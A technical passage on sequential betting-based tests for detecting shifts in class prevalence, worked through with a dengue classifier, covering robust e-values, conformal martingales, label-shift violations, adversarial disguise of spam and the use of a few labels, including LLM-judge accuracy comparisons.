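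In an outbreak, the wealth now takes about 63 patients to reach the threshold, instead of 37. The higher threshold accounts for about eight of the extra patients, and the worse payoffs account for the rest. Detection slows much more for small changes. A rise to 40% prevalence takes about 3,300 patients to detect instead of 500. The test is not designed to detect a rise to less than about 36%, because the predicted-positive share would stay below the limit.

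More null data bring the limit closer to the estimate. With 5,707 ordinary patients, as many as Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, the limit would be 34.8% and the wait about 52 patients. The limit also depends on the method used to calculate it. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that observations be independent and bounded, but note that it can be loose when the observations vary little. For 1,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.3 percentage points to the estimated share, while the normal approximation adds 2.9.

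A robust e-value gives the same protection in a different way. Its expected value is at most 1 under every null distribution in some neighbourhood of the estimated one. To construct it, the analyst divides the ordinary e-value by its largest expected value in this neighbourhood. For the dengue predictions and null shares up to 36.5%, that largest value is 1.026, so the multipliers fall from 1.59 and 0.70 to 1.55 and 0.68. This is also a bet against the upper limit, but with a larger stake, and it would take about 65 patients.

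Robust e-values are more general because the neighbourhood can include errors in more than the average. Suppose that each patient's true null distribution, given the earlier patients, is within a total variation distance ν of the estimated one. The expected e-value is then at most

1 + ν · (largest payoff − smallest payoff)

For the score-based bet on 68%, the payoffs range from 0.46 to 2.27, so ν = 0.02 gives a divisor of 1.036. Dividing by it lowers the log e-value by 0.036 nats per patient but keeps the false-alarm probability below 5% however long the test runs. In the theorem of Tenzer and colleagues, the error instead adds to the false-alarm probability and grows with the length of the run. Dividing by a constant requires bounded payoffs. Choi's payoffs have no upper limit, so an analyst would have to cap them first. The analyst must also justify the choice of ν, because the guarantee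 fails if the true distance is larger than ν.

### Pairing new patients with old ones

Sequential two-sample tests avoid estimating the null distribution. They test whether two streams have the same distribution, whatever it is. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) gives a general framework for building such tests, which adapt the sample size to the difference between the streams without needing it specified in advance.

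Ramdas analyses a version in which each bet uses one old observation x and one new observation y. Before seeing the pair, the bettor chooses a function h(z), a guess at the probability that an observation z is old rather than new. The payoff is

e = 4 · h(x) · (1 − h(y))

If both observations are independent and have the same distribution, h has the same average, a, for both. The expected payoff is then 4a(1 − a), which is at most 1. So the bet is valid for any h, even one the clinic calculated from inaccurate estimates.

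For the outbreak, the best guess is h = 0.39 for a predicted positive and 0.59 for a predicted negative. A pair multiplies the wealth by 1.44 if the old patient is predicted negative and the new one positive, and by 0.64 if the predictions are reversed. If both predictions are the same, the wealth falls by 3% to 5%.

The highest possible growth rate per pair is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the old and new distributions from their average, which equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the dengue predictions, this is 0.040 nats, about half the 0.082 nats with a known null. Ramdas also shows that using more old observations per new one raises the rate, which approaches the known-null rate when the old sample is far larger than the new one.

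The table compares the remedies when the bet is right for each outbreak. All figures are approximate, and the upper limit is based on data from 1,000 past patients.

| Method | Patients until alarm, rise to 68% | Patients until alarm, rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Null share known exactly | 37 | 500 |
| Bet against the upper limit | 63 | 3,300 |
| Two-sample test, one old record per new patient | 75 | 1,020 |
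| Two-sample test, ten old records per new patient | 40 | 560 |

Either two-sample test detects the smaller outbreak much faster than the upper limit does, but both tests use up old records. With ten old records per new patient, detecting the larger outbreak takes about 400 old records and detecting the smaller one takes about 5,600. The tests also use up records when there is no outbreak, so a clinic with 1,000 old records could run the one-to-one test for only 1,000 patients and the ten-to-one test for only 100.

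### Ranking new scores among the old

Conformal test martingales also avoid specifying the null distribution, but they don't use up records. They test whether the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. For each new patient, the clinic calculates the proportion of all earlier scores, old and new, that are below the new one, breaking ties at random. This proportion is a conformal p-value. According to *WATCH* (2025), these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the data are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to combine them into a running measure of evidence with an anytime-valid guarantee. For example, the multiplier 1 + λ(p − ½), where p is the p-value, averages 1 under exchangeability for any λ from −2 to 2.

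The guarantee is exact for any number of old records. With many old records, a well-chosen bet on the ranks can grow nearly as fast as a bet on the scores themselves, because ranks preserve the order of the scores.

The disadvantage is that every new patient joins the reference set, so after a change the set fills with post-change observations, which make later ones look less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

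Since the dengue classifier ranks patients with dengue above the others about 80% of the time, the average rank of a new patient rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.614 at the start of the outbreak. If the reference set starts with 1,000 ordinary patients, the average is still 0.609 after 50 outbreak patients have joined it, but only 0.557 after 1,000. This contamination hardly affects the detection of a large, sudden outbreak, but it is more serious when the reference set is small or the change is too small to detect quickly.

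### The danger of reusing one pool

Ranking every new patient against the same fixed pool of old records would prevent contamination, but the pool's random error would then affect every rank in the same direction. Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that the product of individually valid e-values need not be an e-process.

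To see why, suppose the pool contains only one old patient. The first new patient is equally likely to score above or below that patient, so a payoff of 1.5 for "above" and 0.5 for "below" is fair. But if the first three new patients all score above, the old patient's score was probably low. The fourth then scores above with probability 4/5, and the expected payoff is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. After ten patients, the expected wealth is 7.9 instead of 1.

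With a larger pool, the same problem develops more slowly. If the clinic estimates the predicted-positive share once from 1,000 old patients and keeps using that estimate to bet on 68%, its expected wealth is about 2.4 after 100 ordinary patients and 33 after 200, averaged over all the pools it might have drawn. As with the mean score of 0.31, a few lucky runs account for most of this average.

Using fresh null data for every bet would solve the problem, but few clinics could collect enough. In their simulations, Tenzer and colleagues drew 128 new null datasets at each step. With 15 labelled and 30 unlabelled points in each dataset, a run of 500 steps needs about 2.9 million null observations.

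In practice, monitors use a single reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each of four classifiers' scores with 500 benign scores. The paper reports false-alarm rates of at most 1% on streams without a shift. These rates are measured, and the argument from independent p-values can't guarantee them because all the p-values depend on the same 500 scores.

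Shaer and colleagues keep the pool fixed and add a penalty for its error. Liu and colleagues explain that the method builds a confidence band around the pool's cumulative distribution and penalizes each bet in proportion to its size and the band's width. If the band misses the true distribution with probability at most δ, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ. Setting both α and δ to 2.5% keeps this bound just below 5%.

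The penalty can be larger than the signal when there are few old patients. With 1,000 old patients, a standard band with δ = 2.5% extends 0.047 on either side, which removes about two fifths of the outbreak's rank shift of 0.114. With 100 old patients, it extends 0.148, which is more than the entire shift, so the bet would lose even during the outbreak.

The penalty also applies to bets made before any shift occurs. Liu and colleagues therefore spread the starting money over accounts opened at different times, as Shin and colleagues suggest for limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, when a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary observations, this detector found it two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods did.

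Kuang and Xia take account of the dependence between ranks instead of adding a penalty. The n scores in the pool divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new patient falls into a particular gap is

(1 + number of earlier new patients in that gap) / (n + t)

A gap that has already received many patients is probably wide, so it will probably receive more. For the pool of one, this formula gives the 4/5 used above. A bettor who calculates the expected payoff from these probabilities can make each bet fair given all the earlier ranks, so the 5% guarantee holds without any allowance for a bad pool. A version of this test that targets upward and downward shifts reached 80% detection sooner than the penalized method in all the synthetic settings that Kuang and Xia took from Shaer and colleagues.

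After a change, however, the test treats part of the new pattern as a peculiarity of the pool. If the outbreak begins with the first patient, the average signal at patient t is multiplied by about (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of old records. With 1,000 old records, 91% of the signal remains at the 100th patient and half at the 1,000th, almost the same loss as from contamination. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed number of old records limits the power of every method whose false-alarm guarantee holds for all score distributions.

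## What if the classes themselves start to look different?

Under label shift, patients with dengue look as they did in the old records, and so do patients without it. If either group starts to look different, the clinic may mistake that change for an outbreak. It may also miss a real outbreak if the change cancels out the outbreak's effect on the scores.

### A false rise and a hidden one

Suppose another fever reaches the area and, like dengue, lowers the white cell count. It soon accounts for a sixth of the patients without dengue, and the classifier flags 60% of those who have it. Specificity among all patients without dengue then falls from 82% to 75%. The prevalence of dengue is still 30%, but the predicted-positive share rises from 33.6% to

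0.70 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 38.5%

The clinic's formula converts this into a prevalence of (0.385 − 0.18)/0.52, or 39%. With a bet on a rise to 40%, the wealth would reach 20 after about 570 patients, compared with about 500 if prevalence really had risen to 40%.

The e-value still correctly measures evidence against the hypothesis that the features are distributed as before, a hypothesis that is now false. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on label shift, because it applies only while nothing has changed. But a large e-value doesn't show that the class proportions have changed. The correction formula relies on the old sensitivity and specificity, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains, but the new fever has changed the specificity.

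The new fever changes the predicted-positive share without changing the class proportions. The reverse can happen too. Suppose prevalence rises to 40%, but a quarter of the dengue patients now have the same features as patients without dengue, perhaps because news of the outbreak brings them in before their blood counts have changed. Sensitivity falls to 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 57%, and the predicted-positive share is

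0.57 × 0.40 + 0.18 × 0.60 = 33.6%

This is the share in ordinary times. The whole distribution of the features is also unchanged, since 30% of patients look like the old dengue patients and 70% look like the others. No test that uses only the features can detect this outbreak, however many patients the clinic sees.

In general, if sensitivity changes by a and specificity by b, the formula gives on average

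π + (a · π − b · (1 − π)) / 0.52

instead of the true prevalence π. At a prevalence of 30%, each percentage point of lost specificity raises the estimate by 1.35 points, while each point of lost sensitivity lowers it by 0.58. The clinic therefore has more to fear from changes among the patients without dengue. They are the majority, and they are also a mixed group, whose only common feature is that they have something else.

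An outbreak can change prevalence and symptoms at the same time, so the two errors need not be rare coincidences. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) cites the COVID-19 epidemic, when the rate of positive cases changed along with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

### A detector that bets on the wrong change

In Scenario 2, Evans and G'Sell simulated how such changes affect detection speed. The set-up is the same as in Scenario 1, where the positive class rises from 40% to 70%, but the class means, which are 0 and 1.5 before the change, also move.

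The table compares the CUSUM detector that uses classifier scores with the less specialized nonparametric tests on the same scores. Each cell lists the CUSUM detector's average delay first, at an average run length of about 500. The columns differ in the variance of the positive class, and the first row repeats the results from Scenario 1.

| Means after the change (negative, positive) | Variance 1 | Variance 2 | Variance 4 |
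|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.5 (label shift holds) | 28.8 / 35.0 | 34.0 / 42.4 | 41.8 / 52.1 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 70.2 / 64.4 | 70.9 / 74.6 | 73.8 / 77.0 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 184 / 92.1 | 123 / 109 | 103 / 88.9 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 541 / 177 | 225 / 196 | 146 / 107 |

Evans and G'Sell describe the second row as approximate label shift and conclude that their method still performs well under mild violations. It keeps up with the nonparametric tests there, although its own delay more than doubles at a variance of 1. In the last row, the nonparametric tests are faster in every column. The delay of 541 is longer than the average time to a false alarm, so an alarm from that detector would not be evidence of a change.

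This is because the CUSUM detector responds to higher scores, but the inputs have hardly moved in that direction. Each feature's overall mean is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60 before the change and, in the last row, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 afterwards. The class means are now 0.5 apart instead of 1.5, so the inputs are less spread out, and the nonparametric tests can detect this. A CUSUM detector with the true likelihood ratio needed only 28.9 observations, so the change was easy to detect when its form was known.

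### Looking for a mixture that fits

With only predicted classes, the clinic can rule out label shift only if the predicted-positive share falls outside the range from 18% to 70%. Scores allow a stricter check. Suppose we sort patients by score into three bands, and the classifier clears the low band and flags the other two. The percentages in this example are invented but consistent with the classifier's 70% sensitivity and 82% specificity.

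| Score | Old patients with dengue | Old patients without dengue | Expected at 39% prevalence | Observed with the new fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 82% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Medium | 30% | 13% | 19.7% | 23.0% |
| High | 40% | 5% | 18.8% | 15.5% |

The last column assumes that prevalence is 30% and that the new fever moves patients from the low band to the medium one. A prevalence of 39% fits the low band exactly but not the other two. No prevalence fits all three, so the label shift assumption is false. The misfit is small, though, so even if the clinic knew the old percentages exactly, it would need about 750 patients after the change for an 80% chance of detecting the misfit with a test at the 5% level.

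*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) develops this check for continuous scores. The test statistic is the smallest distance between the distribution of the new scores and any mixture of the two old class distributions. To see how large that distance would be by chance, the analyst estimates the new prevalence, simulates many datasets in which label shift holds, and computes the statistic for each. The test uses a fixed batch, so the clinic should choose the batch size in advance. The batch should start with patients who arrive after the alarm, because the scores that triggered it are likely to be unusual partly by chance.

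The test checks the assumption that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. This assumption is weaker than label shift because other features can change without harming an estimate based on the scores.

A good fit doesn't confirm even this weaker assumption. In one of the paper's simulations, the old negative scores had a mean of 0, the old positive scores had a mean of 2, and the positive class grew from 20% to 60%. When the negative scores kept their mean, the test rejected about 5% of the time, as it should. When their mean moved, the test usually had high power, but its power dropped around a mean of 2, because all the new scores then looked like old positive ones and a mixture with 100% positives fitted perfectly.

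The test can miss the new fever in the same way. If 13.5% of the patients without dengue had a fever that affected the eight measurements exactly as dengue does, specificity would again be 75%. The features would then have exactly the same distribution as in a real rise to 39%. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states more generally that it isn't feasible to meaningfully predict the new labels, or their distribution, without assuming something about the kind of shift. A direct test would compare the features class by class, as in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), but this requires labels for some of the new data.

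### Separating prevalence from appearance in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, look for a mixture that fits whole images. Their method first tests whether new images differ from a reference set. If they do, it estimates the new class proportions, resamples the reference images to match them, and compares the two sets again. If the difference is no longer significant, the method attributes it to prevalence. If the difference persists, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the classifier's outputs indicates whether prevalence has changed too. (The paper defines prevalence shift by a fixed P(Y|X), but the resampling step relies on a fixed P(X|Y).)

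The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It correctly identified shifts in prevalence alone 85% of the time on average with 500 new images, and 95% of the time with 1,000. When prevalence and appearance changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. It was right 75% of the time on one chest X-ray dataset in which the proportion of women changed along with the prevalence of pneumonia.

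These figures are for artificial shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the prevalence by resampling images, so label shift held exactly when they changed nothing else. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a real change in prevalence leaves the appearance of each class unchanged. The method also attributes a shift to prevalence when the second comparison finds no significant difference, which may only mean that the test had too few images to detect one.

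Their comparison of detectors is more relevant to a monitor that uses classifier scores. Tests on the classifier's outputs were best at detecting changes in prevalence, but they detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women on chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, they detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on image features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. This insensitivity partly helps a monitor of class proportions, because a new scanner that doesn't change the scores can't create a false rise in prevalence. However, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the images still look the same.

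### How large a departure can the clinic tolerate?

According to *RLSbench*, assumptions such as label shift are typically violated to some degree in practice, though the paper doesn't give a figure for how often. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) also describes the assumption that P(X|Y) is fixed as too strong for many applications, and gives the example of hospitals with different equipment. Visual inspection suggests that even CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, two sets of small photographs of the same ten kinds of object, may differ by more than a small amount within each class.

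Both papers therefore work with relaxed label shift, in which the class proportions can change freely and the class-conditional distributions can change a little:

max over y of D(P_old(X|Y=y), P_new(X|Y=y)) ≤ ε

Here D is some distance between distributions, and ε is the largest change allowed in any class. If D is the total variation distance, neither the sensitivity nor the specificity can change by more than ε. The error in the dengue clinic's estimate is then at most ε/0.52. If ε is 5 percentage points, this bound is 9.6 points, enough to make a prevalence of 30% look like almost 40%.

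The clinic can allow for such an error as it does for an uncertain null share, by betting against an upper limit. At a prevalence of 30% or less, changes of up to five points in sensitivity and specificity can raise the predicted-positive share to at most 38.6%. Betting on a prevalence of 68% against this limit multiplies the wealth by 1.38 after each positive prediction and by 0.76 after each negative one. Apart from the 5% chance of a false alarm, an alarm then means that prevalence has risen above 30% or that the classes have changed by more than ε. If the classes still look the same, the clinic detects the outbreak after about 67 patients instead of 37. A rise in prevalence to 40% would be practically undetectable, because the predicted-positive share would be 38.8%, barely above the limit.

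Choosing ε is difficult. Garg and colleagues acknowledge in *RLSbench* that it is hard to verify with finite samples that the distance is below a small ε. Labelled records from several past years would at least show how much sensitivity and specificity have varied.

Their experiments suggest that estimated proportions can remain useful when label shift holds only roughly. They combined 14 datasets with simulated changes in class proportions to obtain 560 pairs of old and new data, in which the classes often looked different as well. Adjusting classifiers to the estimated new proportions usually improved accuracy when the proportions had changed a lot, but slightly reduced it for some methods when they had changed little or not at all. An error of a few percentage points matters less when the real change is large, so a monitor's estimate is also more trustworthy for a five-fold outbreak than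 for a small one.

### Patients who arrive together

Serial dependence can cause false alarms even if each class looks the same as before. Suppose patients arrive in pairs from the same household, and either both have dengue or neither does. Prevalence is still 30%, and the classifier still flags 33.6% of patients. But a positive prediction for the first patient makes a positive prediction for the second more likely, so the second bet is no longer fair once the first prediction is known.

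For the bet on 68%, each pair multiplies the expected wealth by 1.045. After 50 pairs, the expected wealth is about 9 instead of 1, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If neighbouring patients were less alike than random ones, the test would instead be too cautious.

The clinic can restore the guarantee by averaging each household's two multipliers into a single bet. This average has an expected value of 1 given the earlier households, if the households are independent of one another. Detection becomes slower because two patients now count as one bet.

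### Seasons and daily cycles

A seasonal cycle breaks the assumption that the no-change state is constant. If the prevalence is 20% every dry season and 40% every rainy season, the yearly average may be 30%, but the e-value for a bet on 40% against that average will reach 20 after about 500 rainy-season patients, or ten days at 50 patients a day. The alarm is correct, since prevalence has gone up, but the clinic already expected the rise. In the dry season, the monitor will miss an unusual rise from 20% to 30%, because it only brings the predicted-positive share back to the assumed baseline.

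If past records establish the cycle, the clinic can use a different baseline for each season, as long as it sets the baseline before the patient arrives. For predicted classes, the null share becomes 0.18 + 0.52 times the seasonal prevalence. The clinic could more simply use the rainy-season prevalence as the baseline all year, but detecting the outbreak at 68% would then take about 69 patients instead of 37. Neither option helps if the mix of other fevers also changes with the seasons, because specificity then changes and the label shift assumption no longer holds.

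Cobb and Van Looveren describe the same problem for a model that classifies photographs of animals. A batch taken at night always differs from a reference set that also contains daytime images, so a strict test for equality would raise an alarm at every step. In earlier work, they proposed giving the detector a context variable, such as the time of day, so that it raises an alarm only for differences the context can't explain.

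### Changes in who gets tested

The clinic's estimate covers only the patients it tests. If another hospital starts sending it patients with confirmed dengue, the proportion of its patients with dengue rises. Label shift can still hold if the referred patients resemble the clinic's earlier dengue patients, and the estimate is then correct. But the clinic would be wrong to infer that dengue has become more common in the town.

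Selection by symptoms is worse because it changes the features within each class. Suppose the clinic becomes crowded, and nurses send home half of the patients whom the classifier would have cleared. Among those who remain, the true prevalence is 38%, but the classifier flags 50% of them and the formula gives an estimate of 62%, which exaggerates the rise. If publicity instead brings in people with mild or early dengue, sensitivity falls and the monitor underestimates the rise or misses it.

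When selection depends on something the clinic records, such as age, the clinic can estimate prevalence separately in each age group. The label shift assumption then only needs to hold within each group, as in *A generalized approach to label shift*. Each estimate uses fewer patients, so detection takes longer.

### Classes that the old data don't contain

A new class breaks the assumption that every input belongs to one of the old classes. The classifier's scores still add up to 1 across the old classes, so each input from the new class adds to the apparent share of whichever old classes it resembles. The monitor may report a rise in a rare class if the new inputs resemble it, but may report little or nothing if they resemble a common class.

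The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists a new disease in a pandemic as one way patient populations can change. For the dengue classifier, patients with such a disease belong to the "no dengue" class. If the classifier flags 18% of them as having dengue, the new disease doesn't bias an estimate based on predicted classes. A higher percentage makes the dengue estimate too high, and a lower one makes it too low.

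A new class is easier to detect from the features than from the scores if its distinguishing features were irrelevant to the old task. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that a summary made for one task may discard information that only becomes useful after the change. For example, a rash that none of the old diseases caused would not affect the dengue score, because the classifier doesn't use it.

### An adversary who disguises inputs

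Among patients, a fall in sensitivity would exactly hide a rise in prevalence only by bad luck, but an adversary can cause this deliberately. For example, a spam filter with the same error rates as the dengue classifier might be used to monitor the proportion of spam in incoming mail. If spammers increase that proportion from 30% to 40% and rewrite a quarter of their messages to look like ordinary mail, the predicted-positive share stays at 33.6%. To hide a rise to 68%, they would have to reduce the filter's sensitivity to 41%. If they reduced it further, the share would fall and the monitor would indicate less spam than before.

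Here the adversary breaks the assumption that P(X|Y) is fixed for spam, and the monitor misses the change. The adversary can also cause a false alarm by sending harmless messages full of typical spam words. The filter then flags more ordinary mail, and the monitor reports an increase in spam that hasn't happened.

Monitoring more features makes disguise harder, because the spammers then have to imitate ordinary mail in everything the monitor measures, not only its score. If they succeed with enough messages, the unlabelled mail looks exactly as it did before.

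## What does a small supply of labels add?

A label-free monitor uses no diagnoses from patients who arrive after deployment. Several newer methods need the true class of at least some new inputs. To use them, the clinic would have to send a few patients for laboratory tests and wait for the results.

### Betting on predicted labels

Tenzer and colleagues work in batches. At each step they observe n new points with labels and a usually larger number N without, and do the following:

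1. Estimate the current class proportions from the n labels.
2. Combine these proportions with P(X|Y), estimated from null data, to build a predictor by Bayes' rule.
3. Predict a class ŷ, 0 or 1, for each unlabelled point.
4. Compute the total K = Σ exp(γ · ŷ), where γ sets the size of the bet.
5. Draw M datasets of the same size from the null distribution, and repeat steps 1 to 4 on each of them.

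With K₀ for the new data and K₁ to K_M for the null datasets, the e-value is

e = (M + 1) · K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

It is above 1 if the new total is larger than the average of all M + 1 totals.

Suppose the clinic tests 10 patients at each step and leaves 20 untested, and the only feature is the classifier's yes-or-no output. The predictor assigns dengue if its probability is above 50%. If two or fewer of the 10 tested patients have dengue, nobody among the other 20 reaches 50%. If three to seven have it, the flagged patients do, and if eight or more have it, everyone does. With γ = 1.10, each predicted case adds 3 to the total and each of the other patients adds 1. Here is one invented step with four null datasets:

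| Dataset | Dengue among 10 tested | Flagged among 20 untested | Predicted cases | K | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 7 | 11 | 11 | 42 | 1.30 |
| Null 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 34 | 1.05 |
| Null 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 0.62 |
| Null 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 1.11 |
| Null 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0.93 |

The new e-value is 5 × 42/162 = 1.30, so the wealth grows by 30%. The clinic needs only this value, and the other four show why the bet is fair.

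The predictions combine evidence from both groups of patients. In the outbreak, the average number of flagged patients among the 20 rises from 6.7 to 10.7. The average number of predicted cases rises from 4.2 to 13.7, because more dengue among the tested patients also makes the predictor more likely to predict dengue for the others.

### Fair for any predictor

If nothing has changed, the new dataset and the null datasets are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. We can compute an e-value for every dataset by putting its own total in the numerator. These M + 1 e-values add up to M + 1. In the table, for example, the last column adds up to 5, apart from rounding. Because the datasets are exchangeable, their e-values all have the same expected value, which must be 1.

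The guarantee holds even if the predictor is bad, because the analyst uses the same procedure on every dataset. It also holds for any number of labelled and unlabelled points. It requires the null datasets to come from the null distribution itself. If the analyst has to estimate that distribution, the total variation bound applies.

Ramdas and Wang call this kind of statistic a soft-rank e-value. In an ordinary rank test, the p-value is the share of datasets whose total is at least as large as the new dataset's, which here is 1/5, or 0.20. The reciprocal of the e-value is 0.77, a smoothed version of this rank that can never be smaller than that p-value.

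The analyst can enlarge the bet by subtracting the smallest of the five totals from each of them. This raises the new data's e-value to 5 × 22/62 = 1.77 but lowers the second null dataset's to zero. If the new data had produced the smallest total, the analyst would have lost everything. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) compares two related e-values and describes the one with a subtracted constant as likely to be more volatile.

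The test still needs the label shift assumption when some labels are available. Suppose the new fever that lowers specificity to 75% arrives while the prevalence of dengue stays at 30%. The classifier then flags more of the untested patients, and the average number of predicted cases rises from 4.2 to 4.8. The wealth can grow even though the labels show no change in prevalence.

### What the power theorem proves

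Tenzer and colleagues say that an e-value has non-trivial power if its expected value is above 1 after the change. They prove non-trivial power for a rise in prevalence when the class and the feature are both binary and the feature is more common in the positive class.

A higher prevalence puts more positives among the labelled points, which raises the estimated prevalence and can only add positive predictions. It also makes the feature more common among the unlabelled points, which again adds positive predictions. A larger K₀ then increases the denominator of every null dataset's e-value, which brings its expected value below 1. Since the M + 1 e-values still add up to M + 1, the expected e-value for the new data must be above 1.

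This does not guarantee that the wealth will grow. A bet that triples the wealth or divides it by ten, with equal probability, has an expected multiplier of 1.55, but one win and one loss leave only 30% of the original wealth. Tenzer and colleagues leave the growth rate and the expected stopping time to future work, so for now evidence of the test's speed has to come from experiments.

### How much an unlabelled point is worth

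In the label-shift simulations, prevalence rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Each step supplies 15 labelled points and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones. The feature is binary. When its correlation with the class is about 0.3, it is present in 65% of positives and 35% of negatives. When the correlation is about 0.7, it is present in 90% of positives and 20% of negatives.

The growth-rate formula predicts how simple tests should perform here. These are the approximate numbers of steps needed to reach a wealth of 20 if the bettor knows the new prevalence:

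| Correlation | Unlabelled points per step | Labels only | Unlabelled features only | Both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 250 | 1,390 | 210 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 250 | 310 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 250 | 250 | 125 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 250 | 56 | 46 |

When the label shift is small, an unlabelled point provides about r² times as much evidence as a labelled one, where r is the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the true labels. Replacing one label takes about 11 unlabelled points at a correlation of 0.3 and about two at 0.7. The dengue classifier's predictions have a correlation of about 0.5 with the diagnoses in ordinary times, so about four patients without a diagnosis provide as much evidence as one with a diagnosis.

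The simulations by Tenzer and colleagues show the same pattern, although their bettors had to learn the new prevalence. At the higher correlation, the likelihood-ratio test on unlabelled features was the strongest existing method, and its power quickly approached 100% with 135 points per step. At the lower correlation with 30 points, the existing methods all had low power. Betting on predictions helped most in this setting, with more power than the best existing method for most of the run. So a few labels add little to a label-free monitor if its features predict the class well, but if the features are poor, even a small supply of labels can matter more than all the unlabelled data.

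Tenzer and colleagues also combine methods by taking a weighted average of their e-values, with weights learned from earlier steps. Adding their own e-value to the average increased its power at the lower correlation, and at the higher one with 30 unlabelled points per step. But the labelled and unlabelled points are independent, so a bettor can multiply the e-values from the two groups instead of averaging them. If the new prevalence is known, the product is the likelihood ratio of all the data in the step, and no other e-value grows faster. The comparisons don't include this product, so they don't show whether betting on predictions would improve on it.

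The experiment with Californian insurance data from 2017 and 2019 is more realistic, since its features include income, disability and many others. Each step includes 50 people with labels and 100 without. Tenzer and colleagues make the predictions with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that takes the labelled examples as part of its input and needs no retraining. With just two null datasets per step, the method beat both a likelihood-ratio test on the labels and a prediction-powered test. When the data being compared came from the same year, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

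The experiment omits a test on unlabelled features because the joint distribution of so many features is hard to model. An e-value computed from classifier scores doesn't require that distribution. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with a test that uses such an e-value, so it doesn't show whether the labels were worth collecting.

### Can a judge be equally accurate on two models?

The language-model experiment tests whether model B answers more mathematics questions correctly than model A. Model A is a version of Llama 3.1 8B and model B is a version of Qwen2.5 7B, both trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The judge, Qwen2.5 14B, answers each question itself. A model's answer passes if it matches the judge's.

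Each step has 10 answers with known correctness and 10 or 60 with only the judge's verdict. With 10 of each, every test had low power over the 800 steps, though betting on predictions added some power. With 60 verdicts, betting on predictions added less.

The true accuracy rises from 58% for model A to 59.4% for model B, and the share of answers that the judge passes rises from 55% to 55.7%. If the judge treats both models alike, it passes about 76% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones. But the pass rate would also rise to 55.7% if model B were no more accurate than model A and the judge passed 27.7% of model B's wrong answers instead of 26%. The pass rate alone therefore can't distinguish the whole improvement in accuracy from a difference of less than two percentage points in the judge's leniency.

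One reason to expect such a difference is that the judge and model B belong to the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes if they share a developer or a base architecture. In this experiment, a mistake that model B shares with the judge counts as a correct answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

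A judge doesn't always overrate models from its own family, however. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on mathematics questions, on which their true accuracies were 73.8% and 73.5%. With Mistral Large as the judge, their apparent accuracies were 77.6% and 82.2%. With a judge from the Gemma family, they were 71.0% and 74.9%, so that judge underrated Gemma 3. Both judges put Qwen 2.5 ahead by about four points or more, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

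Tenzer and colleagues compared a model with itself to check the false-alarm rate, which stayed below 5%. This check can't reveal unequal treatment, because both sets of answers come from the same model.

A more direct check would measure the judge's errors on each model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set labelled by both humans and the judge. But even if the judge's error rates on model A were known exactly, a sequential test would need about 4,200 wrong answers from model B to detect that the judge passes 27.7% of them instead of 26%. Collecting that many would take about 10,000 labelled answers. Detecting the rise in accuracy from the labels alone would take about 7,400, so for a difference this small, testing accuracy directly takes fewer labels than checking the assumption that makes the judge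 useful.

### Testing a correction chosen in advance

Suppose the clinic has already chosen a specific correction, perhaps because a health authority reports that 68% of tested patients in the region now have dengue. The label shift formula would then change a patient's old score of 0.10 to a dengue probability of 0.36. Choi tests whether later diagnoses support such a correction.

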